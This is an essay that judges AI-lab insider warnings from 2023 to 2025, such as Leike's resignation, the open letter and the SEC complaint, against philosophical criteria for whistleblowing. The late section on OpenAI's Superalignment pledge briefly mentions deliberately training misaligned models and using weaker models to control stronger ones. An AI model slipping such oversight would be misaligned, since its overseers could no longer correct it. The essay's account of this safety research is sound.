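# Frontier AI lab insider warnings, 2023 to 2025, judged by the criteria for whistleblowing

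## The criteria for justified whistleblowing

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, a number of their current and former staff, most of them from OpenAI, warned that these companies guarded their technology poorly, broke promises about safety, or were racing to build systems that nobody yet knew how to control. Some wrote memos to directors. Others resigned and said why, signed an open letter, complained to a financial regulator or testified before the US Senate. Whistleblowing usually means an insider's disclosure of non-public information about serious wrongdoing or danger, made outside the normal line of reporting to someone who can act on it. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about when an insider may do this and when an insider must, and their criteria can be used to judge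 each warning from the labs.

The question arises because people inside a lab know things that nobody outside can find out. OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, only staff, partners and invited testers could know what it could do. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can test it, but they still cannot see the results of tests on unreleased models, the computing power that safety teams actually receive, or what executives tell the board. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model, and outsiders cannot see how well a company protects them.

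### De George's conditions

Richard De George, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, published the best-known criteria in 1981, in a paper on the Ford Pinto. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another vehicle struck it from behind, and De George wanted to know what Ford's engineers had owed the public. His answer, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives word for word, took the form of a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

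1. the harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable";
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors;
3. having had no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

For a moral obligation to go public, De George added two more:

4. the worker has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that the worker is right about the situation and the company's policy is wrong;
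5. there is strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

De George revised the list for his textbook *Business Ethics*, and Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, sets out the longer wording of the first four conditions. The harm may now come from a firm's "product or policy", and it may fall on employees or bystanders as well as users. This covers much that the 1981 text left out, such as careless security at an AI company, which is a policy and can do damage even if no customer uses a defective product. The worker must still go as far as the board, but only "if necessary – and possible". The evidence must now point to a danger that is "serious and likely", which is harder to show when experts disagree about the odds.

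The largest change concerns the likelihood of success. In 1981 De George required strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm, which hardly anyone who contacts a newspaper can have. In the textbook he requires good reasons to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and a chance of success that is worth the risk to the employee. An engineer with a somewhat better than even chance of forcing a recall would have no obligation to go public under the 1981 criteria, but may well have one under the textbook's.

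TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, gives another version of the criteria attributed to De George. In this version, the whistleblower needs "good reason to believe" that disclosure will probably prevent the harm "at reasonable cost", and need use only as many internal channels as the danger to others and the worker's own safety make reasonable. The phrasing matches a restatement by Michael Davis, De George's chief critic, which Kenyon paraphrases in *Repercussions and responsibility*. The amendment is sensible, since a worker who spends six months exhausting internal channels while the product injures people defeats the purpose of the rule. But it makes the number of channels required a matter of judgement, and anyone who applies the criteria has to say which version they are using.

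### Why three conditions permit and five oblige

De George's two steps make sense only if whistleblowing needs a justification. Many writers on the subject think it does because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, they hold that employees have a *pro tanto* duty of loyalty to their firm, meaning one that a weightier duty can override. Novakovic adds that most employment contracts include a promise of confidentiality, and that colleagues may lose their jobs through a disclosure. Preventing serious harm can outweigh all these considerations. A worker who has first given the company every chance to put things right has also met the duty of loyalty, and so may speak out.

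Ronald Duska, another business ethicist, disputes the premise that workers owe their employer loyalty. He regards employment as an exchange of money for labour, which doesn't create such a duty. If Duska is right, the requirement to report internally first loses its moral basis, but there are still practical reasons for it. Managers may know something that the worker does not, and they can usually fix a fault faster than a journalist can.

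Whistleblowing can be permissible without being obligatory, because the whistleblower may lose a great deal. Telling a regulator that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving people about its products cost Tyler Shultz and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People do not generally have to make sacrifices that large for strangers, especially when the sacrifice will probably achieve nothing. An obligation to blow the whistle therefore also requires proof and a real prospect of success.

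*Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) collects figures on the harm whistleblowers suffer, taken from interviews by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe. Two thirds of the whistleblowers they interviewed had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, about as many had severe financial problems, and 84% reported severe depression or anxiety. Bouville also quotes the political scientist C. Fred Alford, for whom a whistleblower who meets no retaliation is "just a responsible employee". The figures probably overstate the average harm from speaking up, because people whose managers listened seldom end up in such samples.

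Bouville objects that De George's line between permitted and required disclosure takes no account of the employee who has to make it. This is a fair criticism of the 1981 text, which doesn't mention the worker's own losses, but less so of the textbook, which includes a clause about risk. Kenyon would go further and make the duty rise with a person's standing, because people with seniority, tenure and credibility can speak at less risk. By that reasoning, a chief scientist has a stronger duty to the public than a junior researcher. Kenyon also doubts that reporting internally first is as safe as it seems, because someone with little standing may have their concern suppressed and be punished anyway.

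De George's scheme does not make permission depend on documents. Under the 1981 text, a worker who is seriously alarmed and has gone to the board may go public without holding any papers. Novakovic, who lists documented evidence among the conditions for permission and leaves success out, would find the same worker at fault. The stricter reading protects companies and colleagues from false alarms, but it also gives an advantage to any employer who controls all the documents and forbids staff to copy them.

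De George wrote in 1981 that workers may go public *if* they meet the three conditions, not *only if* they do, so a worker who skips one has not necessarily done wrong. By contrast, he wrote that the two conditions for an obligation to go public "have to be fulfilled". The textbook is a little firmer about permission, but even it describes going public without first telling a supervisor as "not clearly justifiable", which is weaker than calling it wrong. An insider who missed a condition therefore needs to explain why, and sometimes has a good reason.

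### Davis's complicity theory

De George's account became the standard one, and its most persistent critic has been Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that the standard theory does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers, and that the mismatches are too numerous to be treated as exceptions. He identifies three, which he calls paradoxes.

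The paradox of burden arises because whistleblowing often harms the whistleblower. If the duty to blow the whistle is a duty to save strangers from harm, it should lapse when saving them would end the whistleblower's career. Almost every act of whistleblowing would then go beyond duty. Yet many whistleblowers say they had no choice, and many of their admirers agree.

The paradox of missing harm concerns disclosures made when there is no injury left to prevent, or that reveal another kind of wrong, such as a falsified record. Defenders of the standard theory can count a false record as a harm only if "harm" means little more than "moral wrong", and then the theory is no longer about preventing harm.

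The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers usually do not stop what they expose. Anyone who knows this has little reason to expect success, so hardly anyone is ever obligated to blow the whistle under De George's criteria.

Davis's remedy is to look for the duty in the whistleblower's own position. Whistleblowers are seldom passers-by; most are deep in the activity they reveal. Their obligation, in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". As Kenyon paraphrases the theory, a person must disclose when six things hold:

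1. the person knows of the matter through involvement in the organisation;
2. the person is a voluntary member of it;
3. the person believes that what the organisation is doing is morally wrong;
4. the person believes that their own involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless they report it;
5. the person has good grounds for both of these beliefs;
6. both beliefs are true.

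Davis's wording of the fourth criterion, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is narrower than Kenyon's paraphrase. It concerns whether the employee's work "will contribute" to the wrong if the employee keeps quiet, not whether the wrong itself would stop.

These criteria do not require a report to a superior, documents that would convince an outsider, or any hope of success. This resolves the paradoxes. We expect people to make large sacrifices, if necessary, to stop taking part in a wrong, but not to rescue others from it.

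Davis's theory makes the duty to blow the whistle depend on being right, so an insider who has excellent grounds but turns out to be mistaken never had the duty. When the danger is a forecast, nobody can know at the time whether the insider is right. The theory also covers only people who still work for the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many readers find this hard to accept because it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Taken strictly, the theory even allows an insider to escape the duty by resigning and saying nothing. This limit matters for AI companies because most of the insiders who spoke in public had already left. One possible repair is to count past work that the company still uses, since a researcher's methods stay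 in the models after the researcher leaves, but this goes beyond the theory as Davis stated it.

### The Challenger case

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis and, according to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, objected that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Davis tests his theory against the later testimony of Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch, to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster.

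By De George's criteria, Boisjoly would have been justified in calling a newspaper the night before the Challenger launch. The potential harm was grave, the engineers had warned their superiors and been overruled, and there was no time to reach a board. He was hardly obliged to call, since a call at midnight was unlikely to stop the launch.

De George's and Davis's criteria lead to different conclusions about whether Boisjoly had a duty to testify. The astronauts were already dead, so if their deaths are the harm in question, there was nothing left to prevent, and he had no duty to speak under De George's criteria. Under Davis's criteria he did, because he worked for Thiokol by choice, knew what he knew through the job, and would have been helping to mislead the commission if the company gave it a misleading account and he went along. That duty held regardless of what the testimony achieved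 or how much he suffered for it. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, people at Thiokol treated him as a traitor, and the company eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly.

A defender of De George can reply that NASA had other shuttles and meant to fly them with the same kind of boosters, so an honest account could prevent further harm by saving the next crew, and Boisjoly may have had a duty to give one. This narrows the gap between the theories but doesn't close it. If NASA had scrapped the whole fleet the day after the accident, most people would still think that Boisjoly should not help mislead the commission, and only Davis can explain why without stretching the meaning of "harm".

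Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, rejects the paradoxes altogether, arguing that they come from misunderstanding the standard view or misreading the model cases, including the Challenger and the Pinto. Kline's main objection to Davis is that if whistleblowing were chiefly a way for insiders to avoid complicity in wrongdoing, it would be hard to see why the public should bear the losses it can cause. Governments pass laws to encourage and protect whistleblowers even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, lose its shareholders money and put its workers out of their jobs, and Kline holds that the prevention of harm easily explains why the public should accept this.

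Kline is persuasive about why societies protect whistleblowers, but the reason a particular engineer ought to speak may well be different. It seems best to judge individual cases by both theories, using De George's to assess what a disclosure could do for other people and Davis's to assess whether silence would have made the insider complicit in wrongdoing.

### Later revisions, and state secrets

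Hoffman and Schwartz (2015), in *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, re-examined De George's list, considering legal protection and audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Both affect how De George's conditions apply. Legal protection lowers the risk of speaking, which makes a duty to speak easier to establish. A committee of outside directors gives workers a way to reach the board without going through management.

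*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) distinguishes the view of whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience from the view that it is an ordinary duty through which an organisation finds and corrects its own mistakes. De George mostly takes the first view. If the second is also right, a judgement of the whistleblower is incomplete without a judgement of the company, including whether it had built reporting channels that anyone could use.

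Neither De George nor Davis says much about secrets that the public ought to know but that hide no clear harm or wrong, or about how an insider should handle sensitive material. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) addresses both for state secrets. Delmas defines government whistleblowing as obtaining and disclosing classified information without authority, so it is always illegal. Delmas calls it "political vigilantism" because the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. This is presumptively wrong in a democracy, because citizens decided together who holds which powers, but three conditions can justify it.

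The leak must expose serious wrongdoing that the state is hiding, or hidden programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally have tried lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think them useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material before sharing it. Delmas offers these as constraints that hold other things being equal, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary or sufficient.

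Two leaks show how the conditions apply. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, reported to a superior that the Iraqi police had detained people for printing pamphlets about government corruption. The superior told Manning to "drop it", and Manning later gave some 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks. Snowden, according to Delmas, did not try to report to superiors. Delmas excuses this because four earlier NSA whistleblowers had used lawful channels and suffered for it; prosecutors charged one of them, Thomas Drake, under the Espionage Act. The leaks also differed in the manner of disclosure. Snowden gave the material to journalists who could edit it, while WikiLeaks put Manning's documents online unedited. Delmas thinks the unedited release may have fallen short of due care, although no one appears to have been harmed.

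Delmas's account adds a good deal to De George's. De George's first condition requires serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. For Delmas, it can be enough that the state conceals a programme the public ought to know about and debate. Judges disagreed about whether the NSA's programme was lawful, but for Delmas this hardly matters, because the public should have known it existed. Delmas also allows the experience of earlier colleagues to substitute for an insider's own attempt to report, which De George's 1981 text does not.

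How far this applies to private companies is debatable. Revealing a company's secrets is easier to defend in one respect, because voters gave no mandate for them that an employee could override. But citizens have a claim to know what their government does in their name, and they have no such general claim on a business. Anyone defending the disclosure would have to show that what the company is hiding affects the public gravely enough to create one.

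Another problem is who decides what the public ought to know. Delmas replies that leakers have in practice exposed secrets whose importance was nearly beyond dispute, and that trying lawful channels first and handling the material carefully remove almost all the risk from deluded leakers. This reply is weaker where specialists disagree about the danger, because careful editing can limit the damage from a mistaken disclosure but cannot make the insider's judgement correct.

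### The order of the questions, and the cases

An assessment best begins with what the person disclosed and to whom. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, distinguishes reports made within an organisation, to a supervisory authority, and to the public through the media, and finds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. De George wrote his conditions for people who go public, so a memo to a director or a complaint to a regulator should need less justification.

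The assessor next asks how serious the harm would be, how likely it was given what people knew at the time, and whether it came from something the company was doing. The assessor then asks whom the insider told inside the company, how far up the concern went, and whether any unused channel had a real chance of working. If the danger was serious and the insider had tried the reasonable channels, disclosure was permissible. Whether it was also a duty depends on whether an impartial outsider could have checked the claim, and whether there was good reason to expect that speaking out would change something without requiring more sacrifice than one can fairly ask of a person. Here the textbook wording is a better guide than the 1981 standard, which almost no one could meet.

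Whatever the earlier answers, the next step is to ask Davis's question of whether the insider's own work would have contributed to a wrong if the insider had kept quiet. The last thing to assess is how the insider made the disclosure, including what they held back. What the disclosure later achieved belongs in a separate column, because an insider has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. Bouville, by contrast, argues that whistleblowing that achieves nothing was the wrong decision.

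These are the cases to be judged.

| Date | Insider | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Left the company and spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI |
| 2023 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with board members |
| November 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and two other OpenAI directors | Dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board |
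| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned as co-leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and wrote that safety had come second to products |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* |
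| July 2024 | Unnamed OpenAI insiders | Complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements deterred staff from reporting to regulators |
| September 2024 | Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI | Testified before a US Senate subcommittee |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI | Announced his departure and called the race towards artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble |

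## Which of the warnings were whistleblowing

De George's conditions set out what an employee must show to justify revealing something an employer has kept private. An expert who tells the public that a technology is dangerous needs no such justification, so an assessor should first decide whether a warning was whistleblowing. Some of the most famous warnings from AI insiders were not, including the one Geoffrey Hinton gave when he left Google.

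### A test with four parts

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of whistleblowing. Hersh (2001), in *Whistleblowers*, reviewed the literature and found that most writers include wrongdoing that breaks no law, but they disagree about motive, who can be a whistleblower, and whether the report has to go outside the organisation.

Sissela Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from inside the organisation where they work, about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Bok finds three elements in the act, which are dissent from the people in charge, breach of loyalty to one's own side, and an accusation that holds someone responsible. For AI, accusation separates the cases best. A researcher who says that the technology may end in disaster may well be dissenting from the employer's optimism, but has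 not yet accused the employer of anything.

*Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, contains the definition of whistleblowing that later researchers quote most often. It defines whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act. Unlike Davis's theory, this definition includes former members. It excludes people who have the authority to stop the practice themselves.

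Near and Miceli also exclude an employee who merely suggests improvements to a legitimate practice, meaning one that members of the organisation and society accept as within the organisation's authority. This exclusion is awkward to apply to AI labs, because people disagree about whether a private company may build systems that it doesn't know how to control. Someone who thinks the whole enterprise is illegitimate will see wrongdoing where a colleague sees a debatable business decision, and Near and Miceli concede that illegitimacy depends on who is judging.

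Their definition does not say whether the information must be new to the public. The business ethicist John Boatright's definition, which Hai-Jew quotes in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires "non-public information" released outside the normal channels of communication. According to the review *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International includes "hazardous activities" alongside corrupt and illegal ones, so a warning about a danger can count as whistleblowing even if nobody has broken a rule.

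Together these definitions give a workable test. A warning is whistleblowing if:

1. it comes from a current or former insider who lacks the authority to end the practice;
2. it reveals something that was not public;
3. it accuses the organisation of a wrong, or of creating a danger;
4. it goes to someone who can act on it and who stands outside the normal line of reporting.

Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, easily meets the criteria for whistleblowing. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, recounts how van Buitenen found fraud and mismanagement at the Commission in 1998, lost faith in the official channels, and sent a 34-page letter with 600 pages of documents to the leader of the Greens in the European Parliament.

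### Whether a report to the board counts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security went to members of the company's own board, so whether it was whistleblowing depends on whether the term covers reports to directors. Near and Miceli found that earlier writers disagreed about this. Some counted only complaints to outsiders, while others also counted internal complaints made to someone other than, or as well as, the immediate supervisor. The argument for the broader view is that going round the chain of command challenges managers' authority even if nobody outside hears of it. Near and Miceli left it to future studies to establish how much internal and external reports differ in practice.

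Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing: A Restrictive Definition and Interpretation*, defines whistleblowing narrowly, as a public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation and disclosure to an external party. A memo to directors would not qualify under this definition. De George's list suggests the same, since the board is the last place to try before going public.

Oxford University Press's definition is a compromise that allows the recipient to be internal or external but requires it to be someone the whistleblower is "not authorized to contact". Oddly, this means that an engineer who sends a memo to the directors is a whistleblower if the company forbids such contact, but not if it invites all its staff to write to them.

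A report to the board should probably count as whistleblowing when it bypasses the managers responsible, because the directors can act on it and those managers may punish the employee. It is still easier to justify than a disclosure to a newspaper, because directors are entitled to know what happens in the company. Hersh cites Bok's warning, which is similar to Kenyon's, that an open-door policy can become a trap if the people in charge planned the abuse.

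### Departures that carried a warning

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the groundwork for current AI, joined Google in 2013 when it bought his company. He left in May 2023 and gave an interview to the *New York Times*. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He feared that fake images and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, and that AI would make workers obsolete. He also thought scientists should not expand the technology further until they understood whether they could control it.

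Hinton avoided accusing Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly". In the interview, according to Fortune (2023), he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology. Truth or Fiction quotes a later tweet in which he explained that readers could have taken the newspaper's article to imply that he left to criticise Google, which was "certainly not the case". He had spoken by phone to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and VentureBeat reported that he would not say what they discussed.

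Hinton was an insider speaking to the public, but his warning was an expert opinion, and its weight depends on his knowledge of the field and his arguments. He revealed no secret and accused no employer, so De George's conditions don't apply. Asking whether he had exhausted Google's internal channels would make little sense, because Google's board could not have fixed the problem he described.

Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024 is harder to classify. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, which is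 a small piece of inside information. But he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, and he gave no verdict on the second.

Brundage wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not publish a list of those gaps. Telling the executives and board was not whistleblowing either, because advising them was his job. He praised recent additions to the board, encouraged most people with the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and said that his remarks about companies neglecting safety were not aimed at OpenAI in particular. He left because he wanted more time for research, more independence and more freedom to publish.

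Brundage's account of the limits on publishing differs from Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish. Two months later, Brundage wrote that some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's policies, but that the constraints had "become too much" for him. Kokotajlo's statement passes the test because he described a practice that outsiders could not see and blamed the company for it. Brundage confirmed that the constraints were tight but did not accuse anyone.

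Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, after four years of safety work, and announced it on X in January 2025. NDTV quotes him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or retire. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports his description of the race towards AGI as a "very risky gamble". Adler argued that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that competition pushes even a lab that wants to be responsible to hurry. He was criticising the industry, and although he mentioned having worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, he did not say what any test had found. He also wrote that he would miss many parts of the job.

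Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, came closer to accusing OpenAI. She gave notice on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving, and announced it the following week. According to Business Insider, she wrote that she shared their concerns and had others of her own. The Mainstream quotes her list of what needed to improve, including decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation, policy enforcement, and the care OpenAI took in using its own technology. In the same thread she said she adored her teammates and thanked her manager, Brundage.

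Krueger also wrote that tech companies "in general" can weaken those who try to hold them to account by sowing division among them. Fortune (2024) took this to suggest that OpenAI was doing so, which is a natural reading given the occasion, though she did not say so directly. An insider's view that the company's processes were inadequate is some evidence, but she described no particular decision or broken policy that a reader could check.

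Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left later in 2024 after nearly three and a half years at OpenAI, and published the farewell message she had sent to colleagues. She said she had been unsettled by some of the past year's changes, which she did not specify, and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. After Brundage left and the AGI Readiness team was dissolved, she could no longer see a place for her kind of work there. She asked colleagues to take seriously that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems, and to say true things even when they were inconvenient. She also praised the company for having supported unusual research. The only checkable fact in the message was the end of the team, which Brundage had already announced.

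### Where the other cases belong

The remaining warnings fall into five classes, and some people appear in more than one.

| Class | Cases | Whistleblowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Aschenbrenner's memo to board members; complaints that reached OpenAI's directors before they dismissed Sam Altman | Yes, if it bypassed the managers concerned; never on Jubb's definition |
| Complaint to a regulator | The complaint to the SEC in July 2024 | Yes |
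| Public disclosure | Kokotajlo's account of limits on publishing; whatever Helen Toner and William Saunders revealed to the Senate from inside OpenAI | Yes |
| Call for better rules | The open letter of June 2024; the parts of the Senate testimony that asked for new laws | No |
| Resignation in protest | Kokotajlo, Leike, Krueger and, more mildly, Campbell | Only if the leaver reveals something new about the employer |

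The warnings from Hinton, Brundage and Adler were closest to calls for better rules, since none of them gave misconduct by their employer as the reason for leaving. Brundage asked for specific policies, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models.

The dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was not whistleblowing. The directors had the power to remove a chief executive and used it, whereas a whistleblower, in Near and Miceli's account, lacks that power. Anything employees told the directors beforehand has to be judged separately.

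Leike's resignation is a borderline case. He accused OpenAI by name of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), but whether this was whistleblowing depends on how much inside information he gave to support the accusation.

The open letter is better classed as protest than as whistleblowing because it mainly asked for protection for future disclosures. De Maria's definitions would also make it protest, but because they treat protest as a group activity and whistleblowing as something a person does alone. The number of people seems the wrong criterion, since thirteen people can jointly reveal a secret. But De Maria is right that people move between protest and whistleblowing. Kokotajlo resigned in protest and then told reporters what he had seen.

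Fortune (2024) also covered Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 and alleged that the company had infringed copyright in training its models. His allegation did not concern security or catastrophic risk.

### Treating every worried resignation as a disclosure

Journalists and commentators often treat a worried employee's departure as if it were whistleblowing. When Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, BGR's writer wondered what he had seen there that made him leave, and speculated that it might have been AGI research. After the board crisis of November 2023, people who follow AI often asked, "What did Ilya see?" But according to Fortune (2024), Sutskever's statement when he left in May 2024 seemed to suggest that safety concerns were not the reason. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated Brundage's exit as one more sign that OpenAI as people had known it was dead, a much harsher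 judgement than anything in Brundage's own statement.

Even careful documents can fail to distinguish whistleblowing from arguing for the right to do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in a passage on protecting whistleblowers, says that employees may disclose information in exceptional circumstances. It then presents the open letter as "in this vein", although the letter argued for a right to make such disclosures rather than making one.

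Confusing warnings with whistleblowing does harm mainly by making the public seem better informed than it is. OpenAI's executives and directors heard about the gaps, while everyone else heard only that there were some. If Brundage's warning is called whistleblowing, people might suppose that they now know what is wrong at OpenAI. The confusion also makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. When five researchers resign and say that nobody has solved alignment, they are giving informed opinions on a question already in public debate. Those opinions should carry some weight, but they don't reveal hidden dangers.

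Calling both Hinton and Adler whistleblowers also conceals a moral question about people who leave, because it gives an assessor no reason to ask whether they left without disclosing a wrong they knew about. Near and Miceli borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman the distinction between "voice", trying to change an organisation by speaking up, and "exit", leaving it. Hersh observes that resigning without whistleblowing is unlikely to affect the practice in question, and doubts that it settles whether the person who left is still complicit. An insider who knew of a serious and specific wrong at a lab, and left with only a general remark about the pace of AI, would be open to criticism under Davis's theory, at least if past work counts. There is no sign that Hinton or Adler was in that position.

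### Why most of the cases come from OpenAI

Apart from Hinton and the Google DeepMind staff who signed the open letter, nearly all the well-known insiders of these years came from OpenAI. This may be because OpenAI gave its staff more to complain about. Kokotajlo suspected that many others who had resigned shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it.

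Other explanations are unrelated to how dangerous the company was. People who leave influence one another. Krueger worked for Brundage, and Campbell cited Brundage's departure and the end of his team as reasons for her own, so these three exits are not fully independent evidence. Reporters also watched OpenAI closely after the board crisis, so a farewell post by one of its researchers could make the news when a similar post from a less famous company might not have.

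The skew toward OpenAI limits what anyone can conclude about AI companies in general. The cases are still useful for testing the criteria, because an assessor can judge each disclosure on its own facts, and they can support findings about OpenAI. But they cannot show that OpenAI was less safe than its rivals, or that staff elsewhere were content. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab produces few public warnings because it is careful, because managers deal with complaints early, or because employees are afraid to speak.

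The same limit applies to what the former employees said about other companies. Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and Adler that none had solved alignment. Both may well have been right, but they had inside knowledge only of OpenAI and were informed outsiders on Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Comparing the labs properly would require knowing how many concerns staff raised inside each one and what managers did about them, but companies seldom publish this information.

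## Whether the danger was serious enough

De George's first condition, as worded in 1981, requires that a product "will" do serious harm. That wording suited the Pinto. Any one car was unlikely to burn, but Ford sold so many that other drivers were bound to rear-end some of them. An engineer who knew about the fuel tank could be almost sure that some people would die. But anyone who worried in 2024 that AI might escape human control had no record of past disasters from which to estimate a rate.

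Taken literally, "will" is too strict even for engineers. Thiokol's engineers did not trust Challenger's seals in the cold but could not say that the shuttle would break apart, and hardly anyone thinks they should have kept quiet for that reason. The textbook's "serious and likely" is less strict, but it still seems to exclude a disaster with, say, a one in twenty chance.

How much this matters depends on the complaint. Some insiders warned of a possible catastrophe, as Adler did when he called the race towards AGI a gamble. Others pointed to a present weakness, such as the security problems Aschenbrenner described in his memo. A weakness does damage only if somebody exploits it, but an inspector can confirm that it exists. A complaint may also be that the company broke a promise, which records can settle even if nobody is ever harmed. Jan Leike's resignation statement of May 2024 touched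 on all three kinds of complaint. The promise in the background was OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to superintelligence alignment.

### The pledge of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and could even lead to human extinction. The company had no way to control such a system, because its existing methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and people could not reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves.

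The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test it rigorously, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. The tests would include deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them. OpenAI promised the research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

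Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received the promised share, citing half a dozen people who knew its work. They said the team had an ordinary budget, reassessed every quarter, that never came close to 20%. Researchers could request more capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

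Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting chips began. Five said access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The team may have lost access because of a power struggle, as the first account suggests, or, if the shortage was always there, OpenAI may never have worked out what keeping its promise would take.

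Nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 found, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is well short of 5% a year, but the last reading would allow it for the first three years. Even after closing the team, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken its literal promise, because it had pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, had expected many teams to contribute, and had given itself until mid-2027.

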